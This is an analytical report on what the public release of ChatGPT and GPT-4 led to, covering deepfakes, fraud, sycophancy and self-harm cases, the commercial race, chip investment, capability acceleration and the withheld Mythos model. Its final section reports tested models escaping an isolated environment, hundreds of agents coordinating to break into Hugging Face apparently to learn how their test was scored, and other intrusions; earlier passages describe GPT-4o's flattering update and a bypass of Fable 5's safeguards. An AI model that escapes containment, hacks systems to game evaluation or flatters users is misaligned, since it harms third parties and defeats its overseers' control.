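The AI imitation of Blumenthal's voice was a good prediction of what criminals would do. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including an apparent chief financial officer, were fakes. Bengio and colleagues consider the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail well documented, but say there is only limited systematic data on how common or serious it is.

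The same technology produces sexual images of real people without their consent. This was predictable, since the security company Deeptrace found in 2019 that 96% of the deepfake videos it could locate online were pornographic. But officials and the press paid much more attention to deepfakes of politicians.

The harm then spread far beyond specialist websites. In January 2024 fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift circulated on the social network X, where one post had tens of millions of views before the company removed it. Two years later users discovered that Grok, the chatbot built into X, would edit ordinary photographs to undress the people in them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

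ChatGPT and GPT-4 had little direct part in this. The images come from image generators, and by August 2022 people could already download one, Stable Diffusion, and run it without safeguards. Holding back OpenAI's language models would probably have prevented very few of these images. It might even have left the public less aware of generative AI while the abuse spread.

### Flattery, dependence and self-harm

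Altman told the senators that OpenAI tried to design systems that "do not maximize for engagement". He said the company was so short of computing power that it would be better off if people used its products less. But Senator Jon Ossoff warned that companies whose revenue depends on use tend to design products that hold everyone's attention, including children's.

An episode in April 2025 suggests that Ossoff had identified a real problem. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began to withdraw the update within four days. It later explained that it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the training that kept flattery in check. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, so a model trained to earn approval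 can learn to agree too readily.

Some users also become attached to chatbots. Over a third of British people have used AI for emotional support or social interaction, according to the UK AI Security Institute. AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, and Bengio and colleagues report that a small share of them show greater loneliness and less contact with others. In a four-week experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab with 981 people, those who used ChatGPT most each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. The researchers assigned people different kinds of conversation but not different amounts of use, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have used ChatGPT more.

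The gravest cases concern suicide. In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old boy in Florida who had died that February, sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. A lawsuit contains one side's claims, and suicide rarely has a single cause, so these cases don't show how often chatbots contribute to a death.

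In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This estimate doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, since suicidal thoughts are common and some of these users may have had nobody else to talk to and received useful help. At this scale, though, even a small fault in how a chatbot responds could affect a very large number of vulnerable people.

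Altman listed encouragement of self-harm among the content GPT-4 would refuse to produce, but that safeguard was designed for single harmful requests. After the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, where attachment and trust develop.

### Misplaced, premature and missed

The table collects the evidence. The final column is a judgement about the fear as people expressed it in 2023, so it may change with more evidence.

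| Harm | What people feared in 2023 | Seen by the end of 2024 | Seen by late 2026 | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election deepfakes | Fakes would mislead voters and change results | Few viral cases, no measured effect on a result | Still no result known to have changed | Mostly misplaced |
| Mass persuasion | Chatbots would manipulate opinion one person at a time | Little real use | AI beats expert persuaders in experiments | Premature |
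| Biological weapons | Non-experts would be able to make them | No significant uplift in early studies | Better plans, no clear gain in the laboratory, more safeguards | Premature, and still unproven |
| Cyberattack | AI would find and exploit flaws automatically | Limited help for hackers | Largely automated attacks, full takeover of a test network | Premature, then largely right |
| Loss of control | Models would deceive or escape their overseers | Weak abilities in tests | Stronger abilities, serious incidents with developers' agents | Premature |
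| Job losses | Millions of workers would lose their jobs | No clear effect | A 19% gap for young workers in exposed jobs, cause disputed | Premature at the scale feared |
| Fraud | Criminals would imitate voices and faces | Large individual losses | Well documented, size unknown | Right |
| Sexual deepfakes | Brief mentions | Widely shared images of celebrities | Millions of images from one chatbot | Underestimated |
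| Flattery and dependence | Brief warnings about engagement | Little evidence | A withdrawn update, signs of dependence in some users | Largely missed |
| Self-harm | Brief mentions | First prominent lawsuit | More lawsuits, many at-risk users | Underestimated |

Only the fear about election deepfakes looks mostly misplaced, and that judgement covers only their effect on results. People overestimated how much a convincing fake adds to older methods of deception. As a result, a senator or journalist who spent 2024 looking for deepfakes of candidates had less time for the fake sexual images that were already hurting people.

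The premature fears give OpenAI's argument some support. GPT-4 seems to have contributed little to cyberattacks or biological weapons, so the stakes of releasing it were fairly low in those respects. People also had about two and a half years to prepare between its release and the GTG-1002 campaign. But much of the warning came from experts reasoning about future models, and officials could have listened to them without a public product. Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma", in which rules made too early may not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed. The wait can be short, as it was for cyberattacks, where models went from struggling with apprentice-level work to taking over a whole test network in a little over two years.

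People may have missed these harms because they involve no attacker. Officials mostly imagined a bad actor using AI as a weapon, but a person can come to depend on a flattering chatbot that works roughly as its users seem to want. A compute threshold or a test for dangerous knowledge would not detect this kind of dependence.

These harms are the best evidence for OpenAI's claim that some problems appear only in real use, since dependence takes weeks to develop and the most serious cases are rare. They are also evidence against its claim that the stakes were low, at least for the families concerned. A smaller release might have revealed the problems with less harm, but only if OpenAI had measured the right thing. Before it launched the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. It had also tested the update on a small group of ordinary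 users, and went ahead partly because they liked it.

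## Company behaviour and investment: did ChatGPT start a commercial race

A company that fears losing customers has a reason to launch whatever users like, even when some of its own testers have doubts. In February 2023, OpenAI said that releasing models could come to do more harm than good, for example by accelerating an unsafe race. By then a commercial race already seemed to be under way, with companies releasing or building models sooner because their rivals were doing so. Releasing sooner and building sooner need separate evidence, because a company can launch a model it already has within weeks but needs chips, data centres and months of training to build a stronger one.

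### The first sixteen weeks

Four large companies launched or presented chatbots within sixteen weeks of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Each company already had a suitable language model or access to one.

| Company | Under way before ChatGPT | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $1 billion invested in OpenAI in 2019, talks about more by October 2022 | New investment on 23 January 2023, reportedly $10 billion; chatbot in Bing on 7 February |
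| Google | LaMDA, a conversational model announced in 2021 | Bard, announced on 6 February and opened to a waiting list on 21 March |
| Anthropic | First Claude model, trained in spring 2022 | Claude, offered to businesses from 14 March |
| Baidu | Ernie language models, since 2019 | Ernie Bot, presented on 16 March |

Google's managers declared a "code red" within three weeks of ChatGPT's release, as Grant and Metz (2022) reported in *A New Chat Bot Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business*. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, later said the phrase was not his but did not deny that someone had used it, according to Fortune's *Google’s search dominance made it complacent until now* (2023). He brought the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, into several meetings and changed plans to speed up AI development, according to ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI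 Search*. *Fearing ChatGPT, Google enlists founders Brin and Page in AI fight* reports that Google hoped to launch more than 20 products in 2023, as well as a search engine with chatbot features. Search, Google's main business, was at risk. By April, Samsung was reportedly considering making Bing the default search engine on its phones, which would have ended a contract worth $3 billion a year.

Google could already build large language models before ChatGPT came out. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research institute Epoch AI, lists four that Google and its subsidiary DeepMind announced between December 2021 and April 2022, and marks all four as unreleased. Google has offered most of its leading models to the public since then. ChatGPT therefore seems to have changed Google's willingness to release models much more than its ability to build them.

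Microsoft's plans were further along. OpenAI had shown Microsoft an early version of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, so Microsoft's search team was probably working towards a chatbot before ChatGPT existed. ChatGPT's popularity may have brought the chatbot's launch forward, and it made Microsoft more eager to be seen competing. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", referring to Google.

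Chinese companies also adapted models they already had. Tech Monitor reported in March 2023 that Tencent was developing its own version of ChatGPT and Baidu was about to release one, while investors and researchers asked why China had not done more long-term research on language models. Two new developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, started in 2023 and went on to build some of China's strongest models. But the hedge fund behind DeepSeek had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before ChatGPT came out, so DeepSeek's founding was not purely a reaction to OpenAI.

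The competition was still going in December 2025, when Altman declared a code red of his own because Google's Gemini models were catching up (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*).

### Did the race lead companies to cut corners?

The best-known criticism of the launch came from someone on OpenAI's own board. Helen Toner was one of three authors of *Decoding Intentions*, a report that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published in October 2023. It is mostly about how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. Its answer is "costly signals", statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price if it backs down. The report distinguishes four kinds:

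- Tying hands: the sender makes a public commitment, such as a promise to test its models, that would be embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs: the sender pays at the start, for instance by building testing facilities.
- Instalment costs: the sender accepts a price that it will pay in the future, for instance by agreeing to long-term checks on its AI systems.
- Reducible costs: the sender pays at the start but may earn the money back, for instance by investing in models that people can interpret more easily.

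Toner and her co-authors thought Anthropic had sent this kind of signal by keeping Claude back until another company released a similar product. Anthropic gave up future revenue, which they classed as an instalment cost, and avoided the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". OpenAI had also tried to signal responsibility, by publishing a system card with GPT-4 that described the model's risks and the tests it had undergone. Toner and her co-authors argued that the earlier launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed this.

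There is decent evidence that companies cut corners. The report cites a "green lane" that Google created to get AI products through its ethics reviews faster. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that a Google manager had overruled staff who thought Bard was not ready, though she said she had passed their concerns to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch. *The Race to Dominate A.I.* (Weise and Metz, 2023) reported that a Microsoft executive told colleagues by email that speed was "even more important than ever" and that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things they could fix later. It also reported that Google demonstrated its Gemini Ultra model in December 2023 before completing its usual safety tests.

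These examples show that companies accepted more risk, and the timing and the email suggest that competition was the reason. They do not show that much harm followed. Bing's chatbot threatened some users and declared its love for a journalist, and within ten days of the launch Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges. The company said it had not fully foreseen such long conversations. Microsoft may have been able to discover the problem only through real use, which would fit OpenAI's argument, or it may have tested too little.

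The case that Anthropic's delay was a good signal is weaker, because a signal works only if others know about it, and Anthropic didn't explain its decision publicly until March 2023. Anthropic also couldn't have known in 2022 how much it was giving up, since even OpenAI's employees did not foresee how popular ChatGPT would be. The delay may have been sincere and costly without influencing others much.

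Toner later said that the report enraged Altman and that he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Toner's account, true or not, has no bearing on whether the report was right about ChatGPT.

Anthropic's restraint also had limits. In February 2026 it narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose catastrophic risks. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) presents this change as part of a wider loosening under competition. Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down.

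### Anthropic's account of holding Claude back

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* says that the company trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. The document also says that Anthropic generally doesn't publish research on making models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress, and that it tries to be careful about demonstrating new capabilities.

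Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, talked more directly about racing on a podcast in February 2026. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he said Anthropic had feared a launch would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely. He called the decision not to launch "very commercially expensive" but thought that "probably the world gained a few months".

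The dates fit this estimate. A launch of Claude in the summer of 2022 would have preceded ChatGPT by three to six months. But Anthropic's decision to wait delayed the race by that long only if Claude would have been as popular as ChatGPT later was, which is far from certain. Character.AI opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022 without starting a race. Amodei also has an interest in presenting his company as the careful one.

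Holding back a finished model creates a small overhang, which is the word Amodei used for the delay. Once ChatGPT had started the competition, Anthropic could release Claude quickly, and it did so on the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. Because of the delay, the public waited longer for the first capable chatbot and had less time between the ones that followed.

Some people who follow the industry doubt that the delay prevented anything, because they suspect that someone at OpenAI saw or heard about a demonstration of Claude and that the company then hurried to make its own chatbot. One person who proposed this put its probability at about 30%.

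ChatGPT's launch may have been partly a result of the commercial race as well as a cause of it. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread among OpenAI's staff before the launch. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* summarises a later article in which Altman went ahead partly because he hoped to beat a competitor to market. But no public evidence shows how long OpenAI would have waited without the rumours. A rumour also reaches far fewer people than a free product, so keeping Claude private may have slowed the race even if it did not stay secret.

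### Investment, chips and data centres

Investors responded quickly. Stanford HAI put private investment in generative AI at $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. Even without Microsoft's reported $10 billion investment in OpenAI, which the companies had begun to discuss before ChatGPT's release, the total would have risen almost fivefold. But total private investment in AI fell that year, so some of the increase was money that investors moved from other kinds of AI, and some companies had probably just started to describe their work as generative.

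Sales of AI chips show the clearest break. Nvidia, which makes most of them, had data-centre sales of $3.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2022, $4.3 billion in the quarter to April 2023 and $10.3 billion in the next one. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold surged in 2023, then grew about 2.5 times a year from 2024.

The jump came more than a year before the first well-known reasoning model, so reasoning models cannot have caused it. ChatGPT is the most likely cause, but not the only one. Nvidia had begun shipping a much faster chip, the H100, shortly before ChatGPT's release, and Chinese companies were stocking up because they expected tighter American export controls.

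Capital spending is harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* finds that the combined capital spending of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown by 70% a year since that release, reaching nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. But early 2023 was a low starting point, because Amazon and Meta cut their spending that year after building too much during the pandemic. The four largest companies together spent about $150 billion in each of 2022 and 2023, so the boom did not show in their total until 2024.

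Spending had also been growing fast for years. According to Voronoi, a site that publishes charts, the four companies spent $23.8 billion in 2015 and $94.2 billion in 2020, about four times as much. If spending had kept growing at that rate, it would have reached about $373 billion in 2025. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports actual spending of about $410 billion that year, which was only 10% more. But it also reports that the companies planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, which was nearly 50% above the old trend.

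If the companies' spending would instead have stayed at its 2022 level of $150 billion, the AI boom added $260 billion in 2025 alone. The true figure is probably between the two estimates. Demand for cloud computing would have kept growing without ChatGPT, but spending had levelled off by 2023 and few companies can quadruple it every five years indefinitely.

The recent increase seems to be more than ordinary growth. S&P Global (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle made up 13% of capital spending by S&P 500 companies in 2020 and 30% in 2025. Analysts expect 52% by 2028. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that in 2026 the five were on course to spend more on capital projects than their businesses brought in. Companies don't usually spend that much just to keep up with demand from existing customers. But the steepest growth came in 2025 and 2026, so later models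 and their revenue are at least as likely to have caused it as ChatGPT's launch.

### Training runs and release dates

The largest training runs seem to have stayed on an older growth trend, even though companies had extra chips they might have used to train much larger models. Epoch AI estimates that the computation developers use to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. The largest run it lists is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 25 times the estimate for GPT-4, or fourfold growth a year between the two releases. If anything, the largest runs grew a little more slowly after ChatGPT.

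The steady trend in training runs does not rule out the possibility that ChatGPT affected them. Each run on this trend costs several times more than the one before. A start-up can perhaps use a research paper to raise the roughly $10 million that Clark estimated for 10²⁵ operations, but it eventually needs paying customers. The trend might have slowed in 2024 or 2025 if ChatGPT had not shown investors that those customers existed.

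Record-setting models did start to come out more often, but only from early 2024. Epoch scores each model on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 set a record in March 2022, GPT-4 beat it in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 in February 2024, so the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 records each lasted about a year. From then until Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, companies set a new record every eight weeks on average.

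Many of these later records were too small to mean much on their own, and companies had started to release more intermediate versions. The table also leaves out the first GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023. Still, if ChatGPT's launch had immediately shortened the time between major advances, one would expect more records in 2023. Other companies released many chatbots that year, but they were mostly catching up with GPT-4.

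### Why progress sped up in 2024

The best score on Epoch's index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. The change came sixteen months after ChatGPT's release. In the year after GPT-4's release, the best score rose only from 125.8 to 126.6.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and improving two to three times as fast. Epoch's preferred explanation for the acceleration is reasoning models. It reports that since the first of these came out in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year,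 while models without reasoning have improved by 6.

Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three consist largely of mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models by trial and error. Progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

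The timing doesn't fit reasoning models perfectly either. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled human would take. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a discussion on LessWrong, puts the start of the faster trend in February or March 2024, about half a year before the first reasoning model. Several models without reasoning are also on the faster trend. The apparent agreement between METR and Epoch may also be misleading. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post about the vertical axis on such charts, suggests that a shared measurement fault could explain the speed-up in both.

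ChatGPT could have contributed with a delay. A company that raised money in early 2023 still had to hire people, wait for chips and train a model, so one would expect results around spring 2024. On this view, the boom paid for some of the work on reasoning. It probably did not start that line of research, since OpenAI had already published a method in 2021 in which one model wrote many solutions to a mathematics problem and another picked the best. The boom may have brought reasoning models forward by some months, but these trends do not show how many.

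### Were rivals only months away?

Defenders of the launch can say that someone else would soon have released a similar chatbot. They are clearly right about the technology, and could even make a stronger claim, because Google and Anthropic both had capable conversational models before ChatGPT came out.

But companies that could release a chatbot weren't necessarily willing to. Google had kept LaMDA from general use for more than a year, and Anthropic was waiting for another company to go first. If OpenAI had waited too, each might have continued to hold back because the others did. ChatGPT probably prompted the launches of Bard and Claude in March 2023, so their dates don't show when the two would have come out without it.

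OpenAI's schedule is the strongest reason to expect an early race even without ChatGPT. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by the time ChatGPT came out, and Microsoft wanted to use the model in Bing. Holding back only ChatGPT would probably have postponed the race until February or March 2023. To postpone it longer, OpenAI would also have had to hold back GPT-4 and keep Microsoft from launching it.

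It is also unclear whether the race would have been as large without ChatGPT. Investment might depend mainly on what the best public model can do, in which case GPT-4 would have attracted about as much money even if ChatGPT had not come first. Or it might depend on visible demand and build up over time, in which case an earlier hit product brings all later investment forward. The history of GPT-3.5 favours the second view. Developers could use models like GPT-3.5 from early 2022, but chip sales surged only after ChatGPT, a free chatbot built on one, had attracted an enormous number of users. Investors seem to have reacted more to the users than to the model. GPT-4 might have attracted a large audience by itself, but OpenAI limited access to it at first, and many of its early users came because they already knew ChatGPT.

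### How much acceleration the evidence allows

If another product would have set off the same boom *m* months later, ChatGPT brought later progress forward by at most about *m* months, however large the boom was, since its effects would have happened anyway after that delay. The real figure would be lower, because researchers would have kept working in the meantime. If GPT-4 had set off the boom on its actual release date, *m* would be about three and a half.

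Suppose instead that no other product would have had the same effect. Epoch's index then gives a rough ceiling. At 15 points a year, it rises by 36 points in the 2.4 years from April 2024 to September 2026. If ChatGPT caused a share *s* of the extra 7 points a year, progress without it would have been slower, and the same level would have arrived later by

delay in years = 36 / (15 − 7*s*) − 2.4

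| Share of the 2024 speed-up due to ChatGPT | Delay without it |
|---|---|
| None | 0 months |
| 10% | 1 month |
| 25% | 4 months |
| 50% | 9 months |
| All | 25 months |

The last row is very hard to believe because it would mean that reasoning models were entirely due to ChatGPT. The first row is possible but unlikely, given what happened to chip sales. Nobody has measured the share, so choosing among the middle rows requires judgement.

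The evidence is consistent with ChatGPT alone causing an acceleration of anywhere from almost nothing to about four months, assuming GPT-4 would still have been released on schedule. Christiano and Habryka's guesses in early 2023 covered nearly the same range, from 1 to 16 weeks. The two releases together may have caused an acceleration of up to nine months, or longer if Google and Anthropic would otherwise have kept waiting.

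These figures describe how much sooner AI reached its September 2026 level. Powerful AI may not arrive sooner by the same amount, because shortages of chips, electricity or trained researchers could hold back later progress whatever OpenAI did in 2022.

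## Comparison cases: models held back and incidents without a release

If the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 brought stronger AI forward by some months, it matters whether governments could have learned as much without them. Two events in 2026 help show whether they could. In April, Anthropic announced a model it would not release to the public, and in July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. If governments acted only when the public could use a model, neither event should have had much effect on what they did.

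### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* says the company did not make the model generally available because of its large increase in capabilities. The main worry was cyberattack. *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

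Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to defenders. It began with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anyone could read the system card, which was 244 pages long according to Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026).

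A public release gives attackers and defenders the same tool on the same day. Giving it to defenders first lowers the share of attacks that succeed without increasing the number of attempts, at least until attackers get a similar tool.

Software maintainers had already repaired the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws when Anthropic described them. For many other flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that would let it prove later what it had found without helping attackers now. *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing* (Anderson, 2026) reports that by early June about 50 partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding some 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. After a flaw is found, maintainers, many of them volunteers, still have to confirm the report, write a repair and get users to install it. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic named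 maintainers of critical open-source software among the groups it wanted to add next, so some evidently still lacked access.

Even so, some protection came before most people had heard of the model and before any government had made a rule about it. OpenAI's argument suggests almost the reverse order, in which people use a technology, understand it and then learn to defend themselves.

### How governments and banks responded

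Governments reacted quickly. On the day of the announcement, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to make sure they were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, confirmed the meeting on television. The speed is a little misleading, because Anthropic had already been talking to American officials and many of the bankers were in Washington for another meeting.

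Other countries followed within two weeks:

- By 12 April, British regulators were holding urgent talks with the national cybersecurity agency and large banks, Reuters (2026) reported. The Bank of Canada had also held an emergency session, according to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*.
- Mythos dominated the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which most policymakers had expected to be about the Middle East, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026).
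- By 20 April, Australia's markets regulator was monitoring the model, and Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, had warned that no framework existed for governing it, according to The Next Web's *ASIC joins global regulators monitoring Anthropic’s Mythos AI for banking system risks* (2026).

Most of this consisted of meetings and warnings. Bloomberg Government's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported that a group convened by the Bank of England concluded on 22 April that the financial industry was "prepared". The group represented the institutions it was judging. But on 15 May the FCA, which regulates British financial firms, warned jointly with the Bank and the Treasury that current models could already do more than a skilled attacker, at a much lower cost. According to Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations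 for frontier AI* (2026), the warning added no new requirements but clarified how the FCA expected firms to apply existing ones.

The United States went further on 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave federal agencies 30 days to strengthen their own cyber defences and set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. They had 60 days to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered by running classified tests of their cyber abilities, which avoids the main weakness of a compute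 threshold.

The framework was voluntary for developers, though, and the order ruled out using it to create a compulsory licence. Earlier drafts had provided for 90 days of access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A source told Axios (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026) that David Sacks, who had left his White House post but kept his influence, secured the shorter period and helped keep the framework voluntary when others wanted to make it compulsory.

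The order doesn't mention Mythos, but CIO Dive linked it to worries about the model. The link is plausible because Trump had revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and favoured light regulation, so something must have made his administration want early access to models 17 months later. No comparable model was on public sale at the time. Governments can therefore act without a public release, although this order imposed duties only on the government itself.

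### Why officials believed the warning

Most officials who reacted in April had never used Mythos. They were responding to what Anthropic had published and what colleagues had told them, so the case was as much a published warning as a private demonstration.

Anthropic's warning was much more specific than the pause letter or the extinction statement of 2023. Those concerned models that did not yet exist, while Anthropic could point to flaws that maintainers had confirmed and fixed. Withholding the model also cost Anthropic revenue, which makes the decision a costly signal as Toner and her co-authors used the term. When Anthropic delayed the first Claude in 2022, officials had nothing to respond to because the company did not explain the delay.

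Saying that a product is too dangerous to sell is also good publicity, and outsiders had few ways to check the claim. Ars Technica left open whether it was true of Mythos. Around the end of May, Foo wrote for Reuters that early fears about the model helping attackers now seemed overstated. That may be right, but a lack of attacks with Mythos would not show it, because Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders and few attackers could have used it. The UK institute's test, in which Mythos took over a simulated network, is better evidence than Anthropic's own claim because it came from outside the company.

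### Who was left out

Anthropic chose who could prepare, and the public learned only what the company decided to publish. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the partners named at the launch, and its competitors had to rely on warnings from the Treasury.

The European Union had the most obvious complaint. The Commission spent weeks trying to get access, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. The Next Web (2026) reported that finance ministers and the European Central Bank also demanded access, because Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments used and no European institution could see the results. Around the start of June, Anthropic agreed in principle to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA was not testing Mythos 5 until September, five months after the original announcement,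 and still lacked the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

By contrast, ENISA could test GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, as The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported. OpenAI had already been sharing a specialised cyber model with the Commission in the spring, so ENISA's quick access to Astra may owe more to OpenAI's willingness to cooperate than to the release, since a developer can show foreign governments a model that it withholds from the public.

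The think tank CEPS (2026) objected to Europe's dependence itself. It wrote in June that Europe was "queuing" to see a threat to its own infrastructure, and that the American government could block access overnight, as it had just done.

### Export controls on a released model

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for cyberattack. Selected partners received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The public therefore got a version of this kind of model nine weeks after Anthropic first announced one, a fairly short time to hold back a technology.

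Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company could not immediately check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the order. The order was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

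On 26 June the department allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity, according to a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

This episode is the best evidence from 2026 that a public release leads to firmer action. The government wrote a voluntary framework during the two months when only selected organisations had Mythos, but issued a binding order within three days of a public version's release.

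However, the release may not have been the reason for the government's order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of the safeguards and that their report reached the government. Anthropic argues that the report showed nothing dangerous, since every model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the most worrying result. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) points out another possible motive, citing a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this concern with it. If that fear was the real motive, the government might have issued the same order about a model that was never on sale. The order is not public, so outsiders cannot confirm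 the reason for it.

Politics may also have played a part. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a bitter four-month standoff between the administration and Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. But officials' concerns extended beyond Anthropic. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after its own talks with the government.

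The order was quick and binding, but it was also a poor fit for the problem. Reddie argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that export law is designed for goods and information that cross a border, whereas a model like Fable 5 stays on computers in the United States and answers questions from abroad. Hoefer worries that a series of such orders could become a set of rules that nobody has debated.

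### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of several models, including one it used only internally, in an environment meant to be closed off from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems. More than 1,200 AI agents that should have been working separately had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Anthropic then reported that its own models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. Models under test also gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, which led to an inquiry there.

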